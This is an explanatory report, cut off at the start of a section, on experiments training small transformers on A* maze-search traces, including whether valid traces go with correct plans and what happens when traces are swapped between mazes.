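# Training transformers on corrupted, swapped or unrelated search traces

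## Mazes, A* search and the first models trained on search traces

Some language models solve more problems when they first write out the steps of a search. Do they do better because those steps are right for the problem?

It is very hard to test whether an ordinary chatbot's answers depend on the correctness of the text it writes before them, because that text can run to pages of everyday language and no program can check it sentence by sentence. *Beyond Semantics*, by Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) at Arizona State University, used mazes instead. A textbook algorithm solves any solvable maze, a log of its steps can be used to train a model, and a second program can check every step the model then writes. The group also trained models on mazes paired with the steps for other mazes, and these models solved about as many mazes as models trained on matching steps. How surprising this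 is depends on how the algorithm works, how its steps become training text, and what researchers had found by 2024, when every training maze still came with its own steps.

### Tokens and training

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models. It processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a chatbot and items such as a coordinate or the word "wall" in the maze work. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again, repeating until it draws an end marker.

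Next-token training adjusts the network's weights, the millions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that comes next in the training text. For a prompt x and a response with tokens y₁, y₂, …, training reduces the sum of −log p(yᵢ₊₁ | y₁…yᵢ, x) over all positions in the response. This sum doesn't distinguish reasoning tokens from answer tokens, so if the reasoning is long and the answer short, most of the training signal comes from the reasoning. During training the network always continues from the preceding tokens in the training text, but at test time it has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes.

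A pretrained model has already learned from large amounts of general text before it is trained on a specific task. A model trained from scratch starts from random weights and learns only from the task data, which is useful in experiments because the researchers know every trace it was trained on. Test problems are in distribution if they come from the same source as the training problems, and out of distribution if they differ in kind or difficulty. If a model was trained on mazes with walls on a third of their cells, a new maze with the same share of walls is in distribution and a nearly empty one is out of distribution.

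### A* on a maze of nine cells

A* (pronounced "A-star") finds a shortest path from a start to a goal. In a maze, each free cell is a node, and each move up, down, left or right counts as one step. The algorithm keeps an open list of cells it has reached but not yet explored from, and a closed list of cells it has already explored from. For a cell n, it tracks g(n), the number of steps from the start to n, and h(n), an estimate of the steps from n to the goal. Their sum, f(n) = g(n) + h(n), estimates the length of a full path through n.

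The algorithm then repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest f off the open list and puts it on the closed list. If that cell is the goal, it stops and traces the path back to the start. Otherwise it works out g and h for each free neighbour and adds the neighbour to the open list. If the neighbour is already on the open list with a higher g, the algorithm lowers its g instead.

In all the maze experiments, A* estimates the remaining distance with the Manhattan heuristic, h(n) = |x_n − x_goal| + |y_n − y_goal|, which is the number of moves to the goal if there were no walls. Walls can only lengthen a route, so h never overestimates. It also never drops by more than one when the search moves one cell. This property, called consistency, guarantees that A* returns a shortest path.

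Take a maze of three by three cells with the start S at (1,0), the goal G at (2,2), and walls at (1,1) and (2,1):

```
y=2    .  .  G
y=1    .  #  #
y=0    .  S  .
  x=   0  1  2
```

At the start, g is 0 and h is 1 + 2 = 3. The cell above is a wall, so A* adds only the right and left neighbours to the open list. The right neighbour, (2,0), has g = 1 and h = 2, so f = 3. The left neighbour, (0,0), has g = 1 and h = 4, so f = 5. A* goes right because 3 is less than 5, but (2,0) is a dead end, with a wall above it and the start behind it. The only cell left on the open list is (0,0). From there the search runs up the left side and along the top, and f stays at 5 because each step adds one to g and subtracts one from h.

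Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A*, devised the format in which later work writes such a run down. Each time the algorithm puts a cell on the open list, the program prints `create x y cG cH`, where G and H stand for the values of g and h. Each time it moves a cell to the closed list, the program prints `close x y cG cH`. The letter c only keeps costs apart from coordinates. For the maze above, the search trace is:

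```
create 1 0 c0 c3
close  1 0 c0 c3
create 2 0 c1 c2
create 0 0 c1 c4
close  2 0 c1 c2
close  0 0 c1 c4
create 0 1 c2 c3
close  0 1 c2 c3
create 0 2 c3 c2
close  0 2 c3 c2
create 1 2 c4 c1
close  1 2 c4 c1
create 2 2 c5 c0
close  2 2 c5 c0
```

The plan, which is the final answer, follows the trace as a list of cells: `plan 1 0 plan 0 0 plan 0 1 plan 0 2 plan 1 2 plan 2 2`. The prompt before the trace is `start 1 0 goal 2 2 wall 1 1 wall 2 1`. This example has 12 tokens of prompt, 70 of trace and 18 of plan, so about four fifths of what the model learns to write here is trace. In mazes of 30 by 30 cells, the traces average around 1,500 tokens.

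A trace like this should help a model because it breaks a long search into small, local decisions. Lehnert and colleagues designed the format so that each token is predictable from the tokens before it. After `close 2 0 c1 c2`, for example, a model that has kept track of the open list can only write `close 0 0 c1 c4`. The trace also narrows down the plan's cells before the plan begins. In the trace above, the closed cells are exactly the cells of the plan plus one dead end. A trace from a different maze offers none of these benefits.

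### Five ways to make a maze

A model's performance on new mazes depends a good deal on how the mazes were generated. Stechly and colleagues use 30 by 30 grids and five maze generators, three of which never produce loops.

Wilson's algorithm starts a random walk from a cell that is not yet part of the maze, erases any loop the walk makes, and joins the walk to the maze when the two meet. It repeats this until the maze includes every cell, and every loop-free maze is equally likely. Kruskal's algorithm goes through the walls in random order and removes each one that separates two regions not yet connected. Its mazes tend to have short local connections and dead ends. Randomized depth-first search carves a corridor until it reaches a cell with no unvisited neighbours, then backs up to the last cell that has one and continues from there. Its mazes have few branches and many long corridors.

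The other two generators allow loops. The Drunkard's Walk starts with a grid of walls and opens cells along a random walk until a set share of the grid is open, leaving a cave-like layout. The Searchformer-style generator, which Lehnert and colleagues introduced, turns a random 30 to 50 percent of the cells into walls, picks a start and a goal at random, and runs A*. It discards mazes that have no solution, repeat an earlier maze, or are too easy, meaning that the shortest path has fewer steps than the maze is wide.

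In a loop-free maze, only one route joins any two cells, so a valid plan that never doubles back is the shortest. In a maze with loops, a valid plan can take a longer route, so it matters whether scoring requires the shortest path. Stechly and colleagues accept any plan that moves only between neighbouring free cells and ends at the goal. Their plan accuracy is the share of test mazes for which the model produces such a plan. The 2024 papers mostly use a stricter measure, how often a model finds a shortest path.

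### Searchformer

Lehnert and colleagues at Meta's FAIR lab trained transformers from scratch on mazes and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. For each problem, they prepared two kinds of response, one with the A* trace followed by the plan and one with only the plan. In this report, a normal model is one trained on each problem's own trace and plan, and a solution-only model is one trained on plans alone.

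The first test used a deterministic A*, which settles ties by a fixed rule, so each maze has exactly one correct response. A model passed only if its output matched that response token for token. The normal models did this on more than 90 percent of the test mazes, over sequences thousands of tokens long. The solution-only models did worse, although they had to get only about a tenth as many tokens right. They caught up with the weakest normal model when given the largest training sets, but fell far behind with 100,000 training mazes or fewer. Making the solution-only models bigger did not help much.

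Lehnert and colleagues then let A* break ties at random, so that a maze has many correct traces and often several shortest paths. Here they sampled 64 responses to each maze and counted a success if any response contained a shortest path, regardless of the trace before it. The normal models again did better, and their lead grew with maze size. A model that finds a shortest path on one try in twenty would pass about 96 percent of mazes if its tries were independent, so these percentages are much higher than single-answer scores would be. The measure also favours models whose responses vary. But the models ranked in the same order on the exact-match test, which used one response per maze, so the advantage of the traces does not come from allowing 64 tries.

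Traces helped less on Sokoban, a harder puzzle. With 45 million parameters, the normal model found an optimal solution to 90.8 percent of 200 new puzzles and the solution-only model to 86.8 percent. With 175 million parameters, the figures were 93.2 and 90.0 percent. The two larger models found a working solution of any kind about equally often, 95.2 percent of the time for the normal model and 95.7 percent for the solution-only model, so the traces improved the quality of solutions more than the number of puzzles solved.

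Lehnert and colleagues also tried to shorten the traces. They had the 45-million-parameter model generate 32 responses to every training puzzle, replaced the original with the shortest response that ended in an optimal plan if that was shorter, and trained the model further on the new set. After three rounds the model, now called Searchformer, solved 93.7 percent of the test puzzles optimally, with traces 26.8 percent shorter on average than those of the A* program it had learned from. They conclude that it had discovered a more efficient way to search. They may be right, but they selected responses only by plan and length. A response that skipped steps A* needs and still reached an optimal plan would have been selected as readily as one that recorded a more efficient search, and the paper's scores, which also measure plans and lengths, cannot distinguish the two.

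Lehnert and colleagues give an intuitive explanation for why the traces helped. In their account, the normal models, trained with traces, compute on demand by imitating a search that leads to the plan, while solution-only models must guess from direct correlations between maze and plan, many of them spurious. But the two kinds of model differ in several ways at once. The normal model writes hundreds or thousands of extra tokens before it answers, which gives it more computation per maze. It also gets far more text to learn from for each training maze, and that text is correct for the maze. Any of these differences could account for the gain, and comparison with a solution-only baseline cannot separate them.

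### Stream of Search

Two months later, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, reported a similar advantage on a different problem, the number game Countdown. The player combines given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives the small example of making 10 from 2, 3 and 5, using each number once. A depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before it backs up, tries 2 × 5 = 10. The 3 is still unused, and 10 + 3 and 10 − 3 both miss the target. The search backs up, tries 2 × 3 = 6, and gets 11 and 1 from 6 and 5. It backs up again, tries 2 + 3 = 5, and finishes with 5 + 5 = 10. A stream of search records this whole process as text, including the dead ends.

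Gandhi and colleagues trained a transformer with 250 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 such records, for games with four numbers. Twelve search strategies produced the records. None of the strategies was very good, and only 57 percent of the records reach the target. A second model, of the same size and with the same amount of training, learned from the same 500,000 games but saw only the correct operations in order. On new sets of numbers, the model trained on the messy searches solved 51.27 percent of games, while the model trained on clean solutions solved 25.73 percent. The benefit of seeing how a search goes outweighed any harm from the failed attempts in the training text.

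This paper did check the steps, and found that the trained model made an average of 2.2 arithmetic errors per record and jumped to a nonexistent position less than once per hundred records. Gandhi and colleagues did not report whether the errors occurred only in records that failed or also in ones that succeeded. One result hints that accuracy and the correctness of the steps don't always improve together. When they trained the model further on its own successful records, accuracy rose to 55.6 percent and arithmetic errors fell slightly, but jumps to nonexistent positions became three times as common, though still rare. A reinforcement learning method did better on both accuracy (56.5 percent of games solved) and arithmetic errors (0.7 per record).

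Countdown is nonetheless an awkward task for testing whether the steps in a trace must be correct. Gandhi and colleagues count a game as solved if a correct path to the target occurs anywhere in the trace, so the answer is part of the trace. A trace from a different game would contain that game's solution and could never count as solving the current one. In a maze task, the plan is separate from the trace, so a researcher can corrupt one without changing the other.

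### Dualformer

Later in 2024 a Meta team that overlapped with the Searchformer team began to take the traces apart. Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Dualformer*, used the same mazes and the same A* traces, but each time a training example came up they drew at random how much of its trace to keep. There were four levels of deletion, and the worked trace above shows what they do:

| Level | What goes | What is left of the 14 lines and 70 tokens |
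|---|---|---|
| 1 | every `close` line | 7 lines, 35 tokens |
| 2 | the two costs as well | 7 lines, 21 tokens |
| 3 | a random 30 percent of the `create` lines as well | about 5 lines, 15 tokens |
| 4 | the whole trace | nothing |

For mazes, 45 percent of the draws kept the whole trace, levels 1, 2 and 3 were each chosen in a sixth of the draws, and 5 percent removed the trace entirely. Because the model was trained on responses with and without a trace, a single control token at the end of the prompt can make it write a trace first or go straight to the plan.

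Su and colleagues tested on 1,000 new mazes of each size and counted how many got a shortest path in at least one of 64 tries, again without regard to the trace. In percent:

| Maze size | Solution-only model | Normal model | Dualformer, plan only | Dualformer, trace and plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 72.0 | 94.6 | 91.8 | 99.6 |
| 20 × 20 | 56.3 | 98.3 | 90.9 | 98.9 |
| 30 × 30 | 30.0 | 93.3 | 80.0 | 97.6 |

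So a model that had learned mostly from whole or mutilated traces beat one that had learned from complete traces only, and on the largest mazes its own traces were little more than half as long, 854 tokens against 1,538. (Su and colleagues also deleted random reasoning steps from the worked solutions on which they fine-tuned two pretrained language models for mathematics, with gains of a point or two.)

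Stechly and colleagues read the Dualformer results as early support for their own view, since a trace with steps missing is no longer a faithful run of A*. That reading is fair, but the support is limited because every remaining line is still true of the maze in the prompt. Even at level 3, the trace lists cells that A* reached in that maze, in the order it reached them. Dualformer is evidence that a trace need not be complete, which is a weaker claim than that it may be wrong.

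It is not clear that the deletions caused the higher accuracy. Su and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of complete traces and bare solutions, with no partly deleted traces. They write that Dualformer beats all of these mixtures, but in their full results the mixture with 10 percent bare solutions scored 97.7 percent on the 30 by 30 mazes, level with Dualformer's 97.6. A model trained with only `close` lines deleted, and no bare solutions, scored 97.5. Several quite different ways of varying the training text therefore raise accuracy by about four points over the normal model. The heavier deletions do clearly shorten the output, whereas the model trained on the 10 percent mixture wrote 1,720 tokens per trace.

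The column of plans without traces seems to me more informative about why traces help, though it has had less attention.

In this mode Dualformer, like the solution-only model, writes nothing before the plan, but it solves 80 percent of the largest mazes, compared with that model's 30 percent. The 10 percent mixture solves 76.9 percent, also without writing a trace. Extra computation before the answer cannot explain these results because the models do none, so part of the benefit of traces must arise during training and remain when the model writes no trace.

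These models do not simply learn A*. Su and colleagues trained Dualformer on 20 by 20 mazes with walls on 30 to 50 percent of the cells, then tested it on 50 mazes at each of several wall densities. It solved every maze within the training range and 72 percent of those with 60 percent walls. It solved none with 10 or 20 percent walls, although a person would find these easier and A* would have no trouble with them. Su and colleagues suspect that the prompts for these sparser mazes, which list the walls, were too short for the model to handle.

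### Four properties of a trace

All three papers measured answers, and by that measure traces help. Stechly and colleagues write that this earlier work did not evaluate the traces, which is slightly too strong, since Searchformer's exact-match test required a perfect trace and Gandhi and colleagues counted errors. But exact match scores trace and plan together, so a correct plan after a wrong trace gets the same score as a wrong plan, and the 64-try scores ignore the trace. None of the papers reported how many responses with correct answers also had correct traces. When Stechly and colleagues later ran a trace checker on Searchformer's own models, they found many correct plans after invalid traces.

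Much of the argument over such findings comes from running together four different things that a trace can be.

A trace is useful if learning from it or writing it improves the model's answers on average. Researchers can test this by training or testing the model with and without the trace and comparing the scores.

A trace is valid if every step obeys the rules of the algorithm on the problem in the prompt. In the worked example, inserting the line `create 1 1 c1 c2` after the start cell closes would make the trace invalid, because (1,1) is a wall. The trace would stay invalid even if the model then wrote a perfect plan. Anyone can check validity from the maze, the text and the rules, without knowing anything about the model.

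A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation inside the network that produces the answer. A network could compute the path in some other way while it processes the list of walls, and still write a flawless A* trace because training rewarded one. That trace would be valid but unfaithful. A trace could also be faithful but invalid, if the network misread a wall, searched accordingly and recorded its search exactly. Testing faithfulness requires intervening on the trace or looking inside the network, and none of the three papers did so. Stechly and colleagues sometimes use the word more narrowly, to mean that a trace agrees with the plan that follows it, which a program can check.

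Finally, a trace is readable if a person can follow it and get something from it. Fluent English is readable even if it is entirely false. Anyone who knows A* can read fourteen `create` and `close` lines, but few people would try to read 1,500 tokens of them.

Stechly and colleagues do not dispute that traces are useful, and they allow that the tokens may play a role that studying the network's internals could uncover. They argue that the meaning a reader finds in a trace need not be what makes it work. They add that intermediate tokens can have such a meaning but do not have to. The Arizona State group began with validity, the only disputed property that a program can determine for every response.

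## Checking whether correct answers come with valid traces

Stechly and colleagues wrote a program that checks whether a trace is valid by replaying it. The program reads the model's trace line by line and carries out each `create` and `close` on its own open and closed lists, as long as the rules allow it. A trace passes if the program closes the goal without reaching an illegal line first.

### The rules, and one that disappeared

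The version that Stechly and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026 lists seven ways to fail. Each example below changes the correct response for the previous section's nine-cell maze, with its start at (1,0), goal at (2,2) and walls at (1,1) and (2,1).

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Parsing error | `create 2 0 c1`, with one cost missing |
| Wall exploration | `create 1 1 c1 c2`, which adds a wall cell |
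| Invalid neighbour | `create 2 2 c1 c0` right after the start closes, though (2,2) is not next to the start |
| Not in open list | `close 0 1 c2 c3` before any line has created (0,1) |
| Already closed | a second `close 2 0 c1 c2` |
| Goal not reached | a trace that stops after `close 1 2 c4 c1` |
| Trace-plan mismatch | the correct trace, then a plan that begins by moving to (2,0) |

The program first checks for malformed lines, and if it finds one anywhere in the trace, it classifies the whole response as a parsing error. In traces that parse, it records only the first mistake, because one illegal step tends to make later steps illegal too, and counting them all would make one mistake look like dozens.

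The first version of the paper, from May 2025, also required that when the search closes a cell, no other cell on the open list has a lower f. This rule makes the search A*. Without the line `close 2 0 c1 c2`, the search in the worked trace goes straight to the left and closes a cell with f = 5 while one with f = 3 is still open. The May 2025 rules reject that trace, but the published rules accept it, and they also accept a breadth-first or depth-first search in the same format. Neither set of rules has a category for a wrong cost or for a free neighbour that the search failed to add.

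If the program follows the published list, "valid" now means a legal search of the maze, whereas it used to mean something close to a run of A*. The published rules are also stricter in one way, because they fail a trace that disagrees with its plan and the May 2025 list did not. Comparing validity figures across the two versions is therefore risky. The missing rule probably matters little on Wilson mazes, where a normal model in the first version passed the A* test in 95.2 percent of its correct answers.

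### Two normal models

The network has the architecture of Qwen2.5 0.5B, a small open language model from Alibaba. Stechly and colleagues cut its vocabulary to the 944 tokens the task needs, which reduced it from about 500 million parameters to about 380 million, and started from random weights. They trained one normal model on 500,000 Wilson mazes and another on 500,000 Searchformer-style mazes, each for 250,000 steps. The first version of the paper gives a batch size of eight mazes, at which training would cover each maze about four times. The test sets have 1,000 new mazes from each of the five generators.

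On Wilson mazes, 97.7 percent of the Wilson model's correct plans came after a valid trace (another table in the paper gives 97.1 percent). On Searchformer-style mazes, the figure for the Searchformer-style model was 81.1 percent, so nearly one in five of its correct plans came after a trace that broke a rule.

Stechly and colleagues trained the Searchformer-style model a second time from different random weights. On Wilson mazes, the paper reports a plan accuracy of 43.3 percent for the second model and says that 42.6 percent of its correct plans came with valid traces, compared with 89.0 percent for the first model. The second model's validity figures are most likely shares of all responses, not of correct plans, because they are just below its plan accuracy on all five test sets, which would otherwise be an odd coincidence. Dividing them by plan accuracy gives a validity among correct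 plans of 98.4 percent on Wilson mazes and 90.8 percent on Searchformer-style ones, somewhat higher than the first model's.

Trace validity also depends on how thoroughly a model has learned the task. In the May 2025 version, a model trained on 50,000 Wilson mazes, about fifteen times each, solved 50.1 percent of new ones, and 95.2 percent of its correct answers had valid traces. A model trained on 500,000 mazes, about three times each, solved 31.9 percent, and 79.0 percent of its correct answers had valid traces.

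### Where invalid traces go wrong

Validity among correct plans leaves out every response with a wrong plan. The published appendix covers all the responses, and there the picture looks very different. In percent of responses:

| First error | Wilson model | Searchformer-style model |
|---|---|---|
| None (valid trace) | 42.60 | 39.72 |
| Parsing error | 35.76 | 31.12 |
| Not in open list | 10.24 | 18.00 |
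| Trace-plan mismatch | 8.24 | 6.72 |
| Wall exploration | 2.98 | 3.34 |
| Goal not reached | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Already closed | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Invalid neighbour | 0.00 | 0.08 |

More than half of all traces are invalid, and more than half of the invalid ones contain at least one malformed line. Because the program checks the format first, these traces may also contain earlier errors, involving walls or unopened cells, that went unreported.

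The mismatches are the most interesting errors for judging whether a trace determines the answer. In these responses the model carried out a legal search to the goal and then wrote a plan that took a different route. About one in six of the Wilson model's traces that obey every search rule end this way, as do about one in seven of the Searchformer-style model's. Stechly and colleagues take this as a lack of faithfulness between trace and answer. The model certainly fails to use a good trace, but the cause could be mundane. The trace lists closed cells without recording which neighbour the search reached each one from, so the model still has to work out the route from the list and can make a mistake.

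### How closely validity and correctness go together

In the introduction to the published paper, Stechly and colleagues describe a "pronounced lack of correlation" between valid traces and correct plans. They called the correlation loose in the first version. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from the same group, also calls it loose, especially for problems outside the training distribution.

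The validity figures in the main results cannot support any of these descriptions, because they cover only correct plans. If 97.7 percent of the Wilson model's wrong plans had also followed valid traces, the published figure would still be 97.7 percent, but knowing that a trace was valid would not help predict whether the plan was correct. Establishing a correlation requires comparing the share of correct plans after valid traces with the share after invalid ones.

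Stechly and colleagues do not print these two shares, but their tables contain enough to calculate them. For the Searchformer-style model, the accuracy table gives, for each test set, the share of correct plans and the share of those with a valid trace. Averaged over the five sets, 44.7 percent of all responses have a correct plan and 38.7 percent have both a correct plan and a valid trace. The error table adds that 39.7 percent of all responses have a valid trace. The rest is subtraction:

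| Searchformer-style model, percent of all responses | Correct plan | Wrong plan |
|---|---|---|
| Valid trace | 38.7 | 1.1 |
| Invalid trace | 6.1 | 54.2 |

For the Searchformer-style model, about 97 percent of valid traces precede a correct plan, compared with about 10 percent of invalid ones. For the Wilson model, the figures are roughly 98 percent and 3 percent. The correlation coefficient between the two yes-or-no properties, trace validity and plan correctness, is about 0.86 for the Searchformer-style model and 0.95 for the Wilson model, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relation.

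Stechly and colleagues also plot these combinations as confusion matrices, one for each test set. They point out that some valid traces come with wrong plans and some invalid traces come with correct plans, and conclude that trace accuracy "is not a perfect predictor of plan accuracy". In the table above, these exceptions make up 1 and 6 percent of responses, respectively.

Two features of the data make the correlation look stronger than it should. The first is the mismatch rule, which counts a response as a trace error when its plan departs from a valid search. A loop-free maze has only one direct route to the goal, so such a plan is nearly always wrong, and the rule removes wrong plans from the valid group by definition. A correction is to count every mismatch as a valid trace and assume that its plan was wrong, which works against the correlation. Correct plans then follow 83 percent of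 the Searchformer-style model's valid traces and 11 percent of its invalid ones, compared with about 82 percent and under 5 percent for the Wilson model. The correlation coefficients drop to about 0.72 and 0.79, respectively, but remain strong.

The other is pooling. A model that does well on some test sets and hopelessly on others will produce good traces with good plans in the first group and bad traces with bad plans in the second, even if the two are unrelated within each group. Models trained on Wilson mazes do have a hopeless group, since the ones in the May 2025 version solved none of the 1,000 Searchformer-style mazes. The Searchformer-style model has no such group, and for this model the tables allow a check. Over all five test sets it wrote only about 53 valid traces that led to a wrong plan. Even if all 53 belonged to a single test set, the relation within that set could not be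 weaker than this, in percent:

| Test mazes | Plan accuracy | Validity among correct plans | Valid traces followed by a correct plan | Invalid traces followed by a correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 40.8 | 89.0 | at least 87 | at most 8 |
| Kruskal | 44.6 | 93.0 | at least 88 | at most 6 |
| Depth-first | 19.9 | 85.4 | at least 76 | at most 4 |
| Drunkard's Walk | 62.1 | 85.2 | at least 90 | at most 22 |
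| Searchformer-style | 56.2 | 81.1 | at least 89 | at most 22 |

Pooling therefore does not create the relation, at least for this model. Validity and correctness go together within each kind of maze.

The claim of a pronounced lack of correlation is wrong for these models, and even "loose" understates the relation. The data do support the weaker statement that neither a valid trace nor a correct plan guarantees the other. A correlation can hold despite hundreds of counterexamples, any one of which would be enough to rule out a guarantee.

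In the table, validity among correct plans is lowest on the Searchformer-style mazes, the kind the model trained on, whereas the position paper would suggest that correct plans come with invalid traces more often as mazes get further from the training data. Loops are a likely reason, because many different plans reach the goal in a maze with loops, so a model has more ways to be right after a flawed search. The Wilson model of May 2025 fits the position paper better. It solved 2.5 percent of the Drunkard's Walk mazes, or about 25, and only one of those solutions (4 percent) came with a valid trace.

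Some of the exceptions may be less striking than they sound, because a single error makes a whole trace invalid. A model that gets each token right 99.99 percent of the time will still make at least one mistake in about 14 percent of its 1,500-token traces. If the worked trace closed the dead end (2,0) twice, the checker would reject it, even though it would still contain every cell of the correct route. A correct plan counts the same whether it follows a trace with one stray line in a dead end or a page of nonsense. The error table does not show how far into a trace the first error came, or whether it touched the route to the goal.

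A strong correlation doesn't establish that valid traces cause correct plans, because some mazes are easier than others. An easy maze needs only a short search and a short plan, so the model has fewer chances to make a mistake in either. The trace and the plan could both be correct for that reason alone. Stechly and colleagues needed a different experiment to separate these explanations, so they changed the traces themselves.

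### Longer problems and the original Searchformer models

Accuracy and trace validity also fell together when Stechly and colleagues tested a normal model on problems longer than those it was trained on. Plan accuracy fell from 67.8 to 16.2 percent, and the share of correct plans with valid traces fell from 87.9 to 51.8 percent. The nearly half of correct plans that followed an invalid trace are the paper's clearest case of a model reaching correct answers without valid steps.

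But multiplying out the figures shows that correct plans with valid traces fell from 59.6 to 8.4 percent of all responses after the change, while correct plans with invalid traces fell only from 8.2 to 7.8 percent. Almost all the lost accuracy therefore came from responses in which both the trace and the plan had been right. Correct plans with invalid traces became a large share of the successes only because the other successes became less common. If these models have a separate ability to find plans without a valid search, it solves about 8 percent of the problems at either length.

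Stechly and colleagues also ran their checker on the models that Lehnert and colleagues had trained for the Searchformer paper. These models have between 15 and 175 million parameters and a different architecture, in which one part of the network processes the maze and another generates the response. For 30 by 30 mazes, over five runs of 6,400 responses each, every size of model produced a significant number of correct plans after invalid traces. Another group trained these models with its own code and data, so this result is not peculiar to the Arizona State set-up.

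The recheck and the exact-match test covered different models, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. The exact-match test used deterministic A*, and Lehnert and colleagues' normal models reproduced its entire response for more than 90 percent of test mazes. The rechecked 30 by 30 models probably learned from the version that breaks ties at random, which Lehnert and colleagues used to compare maze sizes. Stechly and colleagues also found errors in fewer than 1 percent of the training traces. They wrote their own A* program to avoid the problem, but so few bad examples are unlikely to explain the invalid traces by themselves.

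The objection to the main results also applies here. The Searchformer models produced some correct plans after invalid traces, which shows that a correct plan does not guarantee a valid trace. But Stechly and colleagues' discussion of the recheck does not address whether the models were less likely to solve a maze after an invalid trace.

### Trace length and difficulty

People often treat the length of a model's reasoning as a measure of how hard the model is working. A* makes this testable because the number of steps it takes is an exact measure of how hard a maze is for it, and the length of its trace is proportional to that number. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) compared the lengths of a model's traces with those of A* traces for the same mazes.

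Their model has the same 380-million-parameter architecture and was trained for 255,000 steps on 500,000 Wilson mazes with correct traces. It solved 80 percent of 1,000 new Wilson mazes. On these, the length of its traces closely followed maze difficulty. The published *Beyond Semantics* gives a rank correlation of 0.98, which means that sorting the mazes by the model's trace length and by A*'s puts them in almost the same order. The ordinary correlation, which compares the lengths themselves, is only 0.40. A few runaway traces would produce such a gap, because a trace ten times too long affects a calculation based on lengths much more than one based on ranks.

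On Searchformer-style mazes the correlation was 0.02, effectively nothing. For all the mazes together the rank correlation was 0.413.

Palod and colleagues also built 100 problems with no obstacles. They put four layers of wall around the edge of a 30 by 30 grid, left the inner 22 by 22 cells free, and picked a start and a goal at random. A person would solve these at a glance. In the example printed in the paper, the goal is four moves from the start, and A* needs 25 lines, or 125 tokens, to reach it. The model solved 5 of the 100. On some of the easiest, it kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit without giving a valid plan.

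Palod and colleagues conclude from these results that trace length reflects how far a problem is from the training data, and that the match on Wilson mazes comes more from "approximate recall" than from computation that adapts to the problem. They warn against treating long outputs from reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 as a sign of effort. They add that methods that shorten these models' output to make them more efficient may rest on a false premise.

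The first half of the conclusion is well supported if "far" only means "of a different kind", since Palod and colleagues did not measure distance. Recall is a less convincing explanation, because the test mazes were new and the model could not have memorized the right length for each one. To get the ranking almost perfect on 1,000 of them, it must compute something that depends on each maze's layout, even if that computation works only for mazes of a certain type.

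The reason may well be that Wilson mazes have no loops. In a loop-free maze, the search can reach each cell from only one side, so A* never meets a neighbour that is already on the open list. The training traces from Wilson mazes therefore contain no examples of how to handle that case. On an open grid, it comes up almost at once. In the printed example, A* closes (17,11) and adds (17,12) to the open list, then closes (18,12) and meets (17,12) again. The correct move is to leave (17,12) as it is.

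The accuracy figures fit this explanation. The Wilson model in the May 2025 version of *Beyond Semantics* solved 49.7 percent of Kruskal mazes and 30.8 percent of depth-first mazes, which are loop-free like Wilson mazes but laid out differently. It solved 2.5 percent of the Drunkard's Walk mazes and none of the Searchformer-style ones, where loops are possible. The model trained on Searchformer-style mazes, whose training data included loops, did reasonably well on loop-free mazes, solving about 41 percent of Wilson mazes and 45 percent of Kruskal mazes.

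If a model has no working procedure for a kind of maze, its outputs there are failed attempts, so it is not surprising that their length is unrelated to difficulty. This is little evidence of whether a model adapts its computation on problems it can solve. Lehnert and colleagues had published some evidence on that question for Sokoban. On test puzzles like those in training, when their normal model found an optimal plan, its traces were about as long as A*'s. In the under 5 percent of responses where the plan worked but was longer than necessary, the traces were much longer than A*'s. Trace length in these models therefore seems to be related to how the search is going.

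The obvious control for the open grids is a model trained on mazes with loops, but Palod and colleagues trained theirs only on Wilson mazes, which have no loops.

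## Training on traces taken from other mazes

Valid traces and correct plans go together in normal models, but this could be only because easy mazes make both more likely. Stechly and colleagues therefore kept each maze with its plan in the training data but reassigned the traces at random, so that problem 1's trace might go to problem 4 and problem 4's trace to problem 7. A swapped model is one trained on this reshuffled data.

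### One swapped example

Let maze A be the nine-cell maze from the worked example. Maze B is the same size, with its start at (0,2), its goal at (2,0) and walls at (0,1) and (1,1):

```
         maze A        maze B
y=2      .  .  G       S  .  .
y=1      .  #  #       #  #  .
y=0      .  S  .       .  .  G
  x=     0  1  2       0  1  2
```

If maze A receives B's trace in the shuffle, the training example looks like this:

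```
prompt (maze A)   start 1 0 goal 2 2 wall 1 1 wall 2 1

trace (maze B)    create 0 2 c0 c4
                  close  0 2 c0 c4
                  create 1 2 c1 c3
                  close  1 2 c1 c3
                  create 2 2 c2 c2
                  close  2 2 c2 c2
                  create 2 1 c3 c1
                  close  2 1 c3 c1
                  create 2 0 c4 c0
                  close  2 0 c4 c0

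plan (maze A)     plan 1 0 plan 0 0 plan 0 1 plan 0 2 plan 1 2 plan 2 2
```

This trace makes no sense as a search of maze A. It starts in the wrong cell, passes A's goal at (2,2) without stopping, goes through the wall at (2,1) and finishes in the dead end.

As a search of maze B, it is perfect. The swapped data therefore still contain the format, the vocabulary and the rules of A*, and exactly the same collection of traces as the normal data. The paper's abstract calls the traces "corrupted", but the shuffle destroys only their relation to the maze in the prompt. Part of that relation is length. In the normal data, a maze that needs a long search comes with a long trace, whereas in the swapped data a hard maze may come with a short one. (A random shuffle of 500,000 traces leaves one of them, on average, with its own maze, which is too few to matter.)

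A little notation helps to say what a swapped model can learn. Call the maze X, the trace T and the plan P. Training on whole responses lowers the average of

−log p(T | X) − log p(P | X, T).

In the normal data, X determines T, apart from ties, and T comes close to giving P away. In the swapped data, T belongs to some other maze. On a new maze, X then carries no information about T, and T carries none about P, so the best a model can do is to lower the average of

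−log p(T) − log p(P | X).

A solution-only model learns only the second term, from the same mazes and plans. If a trace helps only through the information it contains about the maze being solved, a model trained on swapped traces should do no better than a solution-only model. It might well do worse, since most of its training text has nothing to do with the maze.

### The first results
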